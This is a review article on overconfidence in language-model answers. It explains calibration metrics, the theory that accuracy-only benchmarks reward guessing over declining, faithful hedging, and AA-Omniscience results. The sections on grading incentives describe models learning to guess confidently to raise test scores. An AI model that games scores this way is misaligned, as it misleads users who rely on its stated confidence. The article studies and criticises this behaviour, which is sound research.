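# Reducing overconfidence in language model answers: accuracy, self-knowledge and how users read confidence

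## Overconfidence in model answers and three ways to reduce it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on language models, which are programs that generate text. A model is overconfident when its answers sound more certain than their accuracy warrants, or when it rates them as more likely to be correct than they are. This problem matters more as people use chatbots to look things up and check claims, because a wrong answer that sounds certain gives them no reason to look further.

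The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found a clear case of overconfidence when it asked several chatbots about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central station. ChatGPT answered that the clip matched footage of a residential building burning on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv, first posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024. The outlet, date and street made the answer look carefully researched, but it had the wrong city. Grok also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, but attributed it to an Iranian missile. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objected that Full Fact had used a channel meant for software developers instead of the ordinary consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the video itself. The objection is relevant to how often the public sees such errors, but this wrong answer still looked researched.

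One wrong answer can't establish overconfidence, because a forecaster who gives 90% should be wrong one time in ten. Judging overconfidence takes many answers, and the result also depends on where one looks for the model's confidence. Knowing how developers build a model helps explain why.

### How models are made, and where confidence can be found

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly but doesn't behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by showing it examples of good answers, then applying reinforcement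 learning, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever responses earn high scores from human raters or automatic checks.

Pretraining and post-training both affect confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that base models, trained on authoritative internet text, rarely express doubt. They also cite growing evidence that a base model's own probabilities match its accuracy fairly well and that post-training weakens this match. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most of the tests developers use to judge models give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so models can score higher by guessing.

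The probabilities a model assigns to an answer's tokens are one measure of its confidence in that answer. For an answer of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This score is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang held the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the answers' original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Across 20 pairings of a model with a question set, scoring after the bare question made the models look underconfident in 18, while scoring after the original prompt made them look overconfident in all 20. A token probability measures how likely a string of words is in a given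 context, not how likely the claim is to be true.

Researchers can also estimate a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. No single reply expressed doubt, but the differences between them suggested that the model was unsure.

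An ordinary reader sees one reply and no token probabilities, so the only confidence they can see is stated confidence, given as a percentage or in words. A percentage is less exact than it may seem, because the model generates it as text like the rest of the reply. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 91% of the figures given by models without extended reasoning were multiples of five, which people also tend to choose. Words are vaguer. A hedge such as "I might be mistaken" marks an answer as uncertain while still giving it. Yona and her co-authors call stated confidence faithful when it agrees, answer by answer, with the model's internal confidence. By this definition, a model is unfaithful if it states a birthday without a hedge but gives a different date each time it is asked. Faithfulness doesn't depend on truth,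 so a model that would repeat the same wrong date every time is faithful when it gives that date without a hedge.

The last place to look is the reader's own belief, which need not match anything the model stated. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* describes an experiment in which the uncertainty language of a model's explanation changed how confident people were in the answer.*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024)

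 goes on to simulate a simple rule that builds on this, choosing low-, medium- or high-confidence wording according to the model's own confidence score.

### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Take n answers. Give each a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy:

overconfidence = (1/n) Σ cᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

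Michael and his co-authors borrowed this definition from the psychology of human judgment and applied it to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence in their answers was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 points.

An average of this kind can hide errors because overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones partly cancel out. In one of the tasks, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, then gave the probability that the guess was close. On average, they gave a 34.2% chance that the guess was within one year of the truth, when the real chance was 9.6%. For a guess within 20 years, they gave 80.5%, when the real chance was 92.0%.

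Calibration is the stricter requirement that confidence and accuracy agree at every level: of the answers given 70%, 70% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures departures from it. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin k, and weights it by the share of answers the bin holds:

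ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Zero is perfect. But a model can reach zero without being any help on a particular question, which is why discrimination needs its own measure. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it has a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting half:

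AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model could halve every percentage it gives and keep the same score.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, responds to both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

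Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

### One hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and attaches 90% to every answer. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong answers given at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 60 | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 40 |
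| 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% on 50 (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 5 |
| 90% on all 100, after accuracy rises | 80 | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 20 |

Attaching 60% confidence to every answer closes the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona and her co-authors use the same constant 0.6 to show that calibration doesn't imply discrimination. The model in the third row gets as many questions right, but its answers are right 90% of the time when it gives 90% confidence and 30% of the time when it gives 30%, so a reader can see which half to check. Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each right answer with each wrong one, which makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, and the two are tied in 750. Counting each tie as half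 gives (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, stating 60% confidence in every answer gives a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Stating 90% for every answer adds the square of the 30-point gap, 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.33. Sorting the answers into two equal groups, with accuracy 30 points above and below the average, and stating each group's accuracy as its confidence subtracts 0.09 from 0.24, leaving 0.15. Half of the improvement from the first row to the third therefore comes from lowering the stated confidence to the average accuracy, which anyone could do after counting the model's mistakes. The other half requires some signal that separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Whether models contain a good enough signal is one of the main disputes in this field, and Yona and her co-authors suspect that they don't.

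### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to make more answers correct. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the model still states 90% confidence in every answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to 10 points and the number of confident errors halves. But readers still can't tell which 20% of the answers are wrong.

Better self-knowledge changes the confidence a model states without changing how many of its answers are right, as in the move to the third row. It can also lead the model to abstain. If the model in that row declined the 50 questions it rates at 30%, its accuracy on attempted questions would be 90%, but its accuracy over all questions would fall from 60% to 45%, because it would lose 15 correct answers along with the 35 wrong ones.

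Better interpretation changes what the reader believes. A reader who has learned from experience that this model is right about 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence holds a calibrated belief, even though the model is just as overconfident as before. A reader can also be overconfident when the model is perfectly calibrated. For example, someone who believes every answer from the third model with 90% confidence, even those the model gives at 30%, is overconfident by 30 points on average.

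These remedies can work against each other. Suppose the third model improves and gets 35 of its 50 hard questions right, but still gives those answers 30% confidence. Its accuracy rises to 80%, but it is now underconfident by 20 points overall. Readers also adjust to changes in accuracy. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop fact-checking once AI is right often enough. A reader who checks a random half of the first model's answers will catch about 20 of its 40 errors and accept the other 20. If accuracy rises to 80% and the same reader stops checking, they will still accept 20 wrong answers.

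### Two senses of "hallucination"

Much of the literature calls these errors "hallucinations", and authors use the word in two ways. Many use it for any factual error a model produces. Kalai and his co-authors, in their formal analysis, count any plausible falsehood, hedged or not. Yona and her co-authors want to reserve the word for confident errors, those stated without appropriate qualification, and they regard a properly hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

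The choice of definition can change a result a great deal. If a stated 90% counts as confident, the third model in the table produces 40 hallucinations in the broad sense and 5 in the narrow sense, from the same answers. A model can also easily get a perfect score, by declining every question under the broad definition or hedging every answer under the narrow one. Yona and her co-authors ask for hedges that follow the model's internal confidence, because uniform hedging doesn't distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones. Their definition suits a reader who can check a doubtful answer, but a hedged wrong date is still an error for someone who needs the right one. Where the difference matters, "error" and "confident error" are safer terms than "hallucination".

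### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on the three remedies comes from several kinds of work, each with its own limits. Theory can show what a given sort of training must produce in any model, but only under the assumptions of the proof. Benchmarks count how often current models answer wrongly when they could have declined, but they involve no readers. Laboratory studies look for signals of error in the model itself. Some training experiments target accuracy, and others target stated confidence. Finding out what people do with a hedge or a percentage requires experiments with human readers. Audits such as Full Fact's examine chatbots that the public uses, usually from the outside and sometimes, as OpenAI complained, through a different means of access from the one most people use. Evaluations that test model and reader together can catch problems the other kinds miss, such as a rise in accuracy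 that does no good because the reader has stopped checking.

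## Theory: why training rewards guessing and how far self-knowledge can help

Kalai and colleagues argue that models make confident errors because pretraining pushes them to produce plausible guesses and post-training doesn't correct this, since most tests reward guessing. If they are right, developers could remove many of these errors by rewarding models for declining to answer. Yona and colleagues suspect a harder limit, because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones can avoid errors only by withholding many right answers too. Only the pretraining part of the incentive argument has a substantial proof. The rest of the dispute depends on surveys, simulations and experiments.

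### Why true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. They compare what the model does with an easier yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier decides whether a statement is true. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are random plausible errors.

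Any language model can double as this classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of statements in each. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. A model that classifies badly must then also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

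The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the model's source.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. When the classifier rejects true statements, the source assigns some probability to statements below the cutoff, and a model with a small δ must assign them about the same total probability. Few of these statements are true, and the model gives each true one a tiny probability,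 so most of what it generates from below the cutoff is false.

The bound can be very tight. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, and the only possible answers are the 365 dates. The model has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

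Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so the bound allows a low error rate. Models can still make errors when a pattern exists but their design is poorly suited to it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three, probably because models process tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right. Reasoning can fix that kind of error, but it can't recover a birthday that was missing from the training data.

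The bound is informative only when δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If δ were not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down would improve the model's fit to its training text. Training optimizes this fit, so a well-trained base model should have few such improvements left.

### Facts that appear only once

The number of questions in the hopeless category depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the items that appear exactly once in a sample. Their share of the sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of a text's 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further mentions should concern someone new. A model can memorise the facts that appear once, but their share indicates how many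 similar facts the text missed.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) to prove a lower bound on errors, but their model of language had no questions in it and no way to decline. The 2025 proof adds both. Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them that are facts seen once, and m the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%,

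error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the lower bound on the error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with a hundred million. More text tightens the bound, but it reduces errors only if it repeats facts often enough to lower s. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model with δ = 0 whose error rate is at most about s, so no proof could raise the bound much higher.

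*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2024 result gives no useful bound once the training corpus is large enough compared with the number of statements it leaves out, which might suggest that developers could avoid the bound by collecting more text. The paper also proves a stronger result about when errors must occur and new lower bounds on how often they do.

The proof assumes that facts are random and unrelated to each other, that each can be written in only one way, that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains, and that the text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are unrealistic, but expect real conditions to produce more errors, since real text contains falsehoods and offers many ways to phrase a fact. The assumption of randomness, however, can make the bound too high, because a model that has never seen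 a politician's native language stated can often infer it from the politician's country.

The 20% is also an illustration. Kalai and colleagues don't measure the share of facts seen once in the training text of any commercial model, so the theorem doesn't predict an error rate for one. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support the relationship. Academic publications are listed on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so not many references should appear only once, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, but it shows that a model can still make many errors when s is low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

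### What declining does to the bound

A model that declines every question about an unseen fact makes none of these errors. The theorem allows for this through δ. In the birthday example, the source answers questions that the model refuses, so the two differ on about 20% of the probability. δ is therefore about 20%, which cancels s and leaves a lower bound of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models. They describe a trivial exception, a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

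The word "calibrated" in the 2024 title means that a model's output closely follows the statistics of its training text, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model can break the first kind of calibration by declining to answer and still have perfectly calibrated stated confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) even write that well-aligned models should be poorly calibrated in the statistical sense.

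Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough, because the bound already accounts for such answers. A base model learns to give them about as often as they appear in the text, which doesn't ensure that it gives them when it lacks the fact.

Declining can also withhold correct answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid errors by abstaining on every input, and asks how much it can answer while guaranteeing that it makes none. The paper connects this question to a classical result in computability theory: for some pairs of non-overlapping sets, no program that must always answer can correctly tell their members apart. This result concerns problems that no program can solve, so it doesn't determine how many questions about birthdays a chatbot must decline, which depends on how well the model can tell which birthdays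 it knows.

### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach models to decline, so a second explanation is needed for why confident errors persist. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than declining earns, so guessing improves a model's expected score however unsure it is.

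To see how common such grading is, they examined ten benchmarks prominent on four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which other language models rate answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even its instructions may favour guessing, because an answer that doesn't help the user gets three or four points, while a fair answer with factual errors can get five or six. The survey covers only the most visible tests, and some less prominent ones treat "I don't know" as the right answer to certain questions.

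The 2026 paper shows the effect of this grading by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the instructions stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed as freely as o4-mini and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that it had previously declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

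This establishes that the incentive exists. It is less clear how much overconfidence the incentive explains, because neither paper tests how changing the benchmarks affects a developer's models. Yona and colleagues discuss another possible cause: users prefer decisive answers, and training on human ratings teaches models to give them. If so, models could remain overconfident even if a developer fixed every benchmark.

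### Setting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues' remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than t.

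| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | If 80% likely | If 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it.)

The rule rewards a model for accurately estimating its chance of being right, but doesn't supply that estimate. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time but estimates its chance at 80%. At a threshold of 0.75, it will answer because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points, but it will actually lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues found something like this in four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added the scoring rule to the end of each SimpleQA question. The models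 declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below the zero they would have gotten by declining every question.

No single threshold t suits all questions, because an invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could injure someone. Kalai and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for testing, because a good model can adjust to any threshold stated in the question, even an arbitrary one, and one model can be the best at every threshold. But they concede that real users rarely state one. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers. Any chatbot that sometimes declines still applies some threshold, which the developer has in effect set for people with very different stakes.

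### How many right answers declining costs

Yona and colleagues object that a confidence threshold can remove errors without losing many right answers only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence, as in the earlier example, can be calibrated without meeting this condition. They call a model's shortfall in separating right answers from wrong ones the "discrimination gap", and the right answers lost because of it the "utility tax".

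To measure how many right answers are lost when a model withholds uncertain ones, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble published measurements, and then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. They then raised the confidence threshold for answering step by step and counted the right and wrong answers that remained. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant withholding 52% of the right answers. Out of 100 questions, such a model would go from answering 75 correctly and 25 wrongly to answering about 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, and declining 59.

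At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95. According to Yona and colleagues, most published AUROCs for factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. Some researchers believe that models contain a better signal of truth than current methods extract, which laboratory measurements could test.

The figure of 52% depends on how the target is defined. Five wrong answers among 41 attempts means that 12% of the answers the user sees are wrong. With the same simulated scores, getting 95% of the *given* answers right would mean withholding roughly 97% of the right ones. This result is so extreme partly because the simulated distributions leave few answers that are almost certainly right, whereas a real model has many, such as the capitals of countries. AUROC alone therefore doesn't determine what share of right answers must be withheld to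 reach a target, and Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off instead of reporting one number.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) ran a check on real models, having each of the four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the first one stood. Otherwise, the model declined to answer. The table gives results without a stated scoring rule. The error rates come from subtracting the published scores, and the last column shows what Yona and colleagues' simulated scores would imply for the same proportional cut in errors.

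| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Share of right answers lost | Loss implied by the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 14% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 14% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 8% | 9% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models, with a much smaller loss of accuracy than the simulation suggests. That supports the incentive argument, because these models had a usable sign of doubt but answered anyway. The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so it would have lowered their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check raised the score at every penalty.

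But no model's error rate fell to 5%, and the experiment doesn't show how much would be lost by reducing errors further. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that the loss could be large. It had already declined about a third of the questions without being asked to, and the check then removed only a third of its errors, probably because the easily detected ones were already gone.

### Faithful uncertainty as an alternative

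If declining is expensive, a model could instead give the doubtful answer and mark it as doubtful. Yona and colleagues propose that models should aim for faithful uncertainty, with wording that follows internal confidence. They measure that confidence as one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict the answer given. They measure the wording by its decisiveness, meaning the probability a reader would give the claim on the strength of the language alone, which in practice another language model estimates. For a single claim,

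faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model gives the same date in seven out of ten attempts, so its internal confidence is 0.7. If it states the date without hedging and the reader takes it as certain, faithfulness is 0.7. If it writes "probably" and the reader takes this to mean 70%, faithfulness is 1. Yona and colleagues report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of this measure averaged over confidence levels. A model whose wording had no connection to its confidence would score 0.5.

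One argument that faithfulness is feasible is that everything it requires is inside the model. The confidence a model expresses has to match only its own tendency to repeat the answer, not whether the answer is true. A developer can measure that tendency for any question, including one whose answer nobody knows. This is a good argument that the target exists but a weaker one that a model can hit it, because a model writing a single reply can't see the others it might have written and needs some internal signal that predicts them.

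Training a model to express uncertainty is also difficult because examples that teach it to write "I'm not sure" about a particular fact go out of date as soon as training changes what it knows. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. This would look like self-knowledge, but the model would hedge even about rare names it knows well.

Faithful hedges also can't carry more information than the confidence behind them. If internal confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, wording that follows it perfectly will separate right answers from wrong ones no better than that. Hedging helps by letting readers decide whether to rely on an answer. If a group of answers are each 60% likely to be right, a model with a threshold of 0.75 withholds them all. A model that hedges gives them with a warning, and readers can apply their own thresholds. A student might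 accept an answer that an engineer might look up. This handles the problem of choosing t better than any fixed threshold, provided that readers take "probably" to mean what the model's confidence warrants.

Matching a model's stated confidence to its consistency gives no protection when the model is consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that better knowledge would have to fix. The experiment with paired answers gives a rough idea of how common they are. If each model had answered without hedging whenever its two answers agreed, the share of those unhedged answers that were wrong would have been 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two attempts are a crude test, because a model equally likely to give either of two dates will repeat itself half the time, so more attempts would lower these figures.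 SimpleQA questions are also more obscure than most of what people ask. Even so, on questions like these, consistency is weak grounds for a model to sound certain.

In such cases, a faithful answer differs from a calibrated one. Suppose a model always gives the same date for a certain kind of event and is right half the time. To be faithful, it should state the date flatly, but to be calibrated, it should express 50% confidence, which it could learn only from outside evidence about its past errors. *MetaFaith*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Yona and colleagues, reports that in practice calibration methods based on factual correctness can make models less faithful. For a reader deciding whether to check the date, the 50% would be more useful than the flat statement, even though it is unfaithful.

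## Benchmarks: how often models answer wrongly instead of declining

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test takes marks off for wrong answers, so it should give a different picture of models than tests that reward guessing. Results for the leading models of autumn 2026 vary widely. Of the questions each model failed to get right, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 59%. A model with a higher percentage can still make fewer mistakes overall.

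### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8), or the county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case (Faulkner County).

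Models answer from memory, without web search. They are instructed to give only the answer, or to say so if they don't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, a reply of "25" to the coal coke question is partially correct.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of replies in these four groups, in that order. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

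accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. By the threshold rule explained earlier, answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. But the instructions don't include the penalty, so a model that answers only when it is 90% sure and one that answers when it is 30% sure can both be following them. A low hallucination rate may therefore come from good self-knowledge or from a cautious threshold, and readers can't tell which from the benchmark.

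Another weakness Jackson and colleagues point out is that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The most reluctant of those models declined only 58% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could take off half a point per error, which would lower the break-even confidence to one third.

### How the measures can disagree

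Suppose two models each answer 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 62 | 82% |
| Model B | 40 | 24 | 36 | 40% | 16 | 63% |

Out of 100 questions, Model A did not answer 20 correctly and gave a wrong answer to 18 of those, so its hallucination rate is 90%. Model B did not answer 60 of the same questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 24 of those, so its rate is 40%. Model A declined much less often on the questions it didn't get right, but it gave fewer wrong answers overall.

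The rate can get worse when a model improves. If A learned the answers to the two questions it declined, it would have 82 right, 18 wrong and none declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 90% to 100%, even though it made no new errors.

This affects Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that ranking and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the benchmark, gets about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, which earns it 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points. If it correctly answered one of the questions it now declines, its score would fall to 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00. The loss is tiny, but a correct answer shouldn't lower a model's score. The benchmark's own index doesn't have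 this problem, because it divides by all the questions.

The hallucination rate is a good measure of what a model does when it lacks the right answer. Readers usually care more about how often they will get a wrong answer, which is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't get right.

### Results from November 2025 to autumn 2026

At launch, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, but got so few questions right that its errors still outnumbered its correct answers. Larger models tended to be more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

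Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to the model's accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gave its hallucination rate as 88%, which suggests little caution.

The table shows results on the benchmark from that point on. "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The wrong-answer column is each hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model didn't get right.

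| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original questions** | | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Nov 2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Nov 2025) | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5, high (Nov 2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (late 2025) | 54% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max (Sept 2026) | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
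| Gemini 4 Argon, high (Sept 2026) | 50% | 15% | 8% | 42 |
| **Revised questions (v1.1)** | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high (Oct 2026) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high (Oct 2026) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max (Oct 2026) | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max (Nov 2026) | 65–79% | 59% | 12–21% | 44–67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max (autumn 2026) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |

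The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The accuracy given for Opus 5.5 is the only value consistent with its index and hallucination rate. The Fable 5.2 row uses the accuracy and index from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which together determine its hallucination rate. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the hallucination rate and ranks its accuracy second to Fable 5.2's, so its accuracy must be between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

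GPT-6.2 Astra may make fewer errors overall than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, even though it guessed more often when it didn't know the answer (59% against 50% on the same revised questions). If GPT-6 Astra got 63% of these questions right, as it did on the original set, about 18% or 19% of all its answers were wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra would make fewer errors than that if its accuracy were 69% or more.

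Comparing scores from different dates also needs care, because the questions changed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, revised ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Models scored 2 points lower on the index on average, and the median difference was only 0.6, so the two versions broadly agree.

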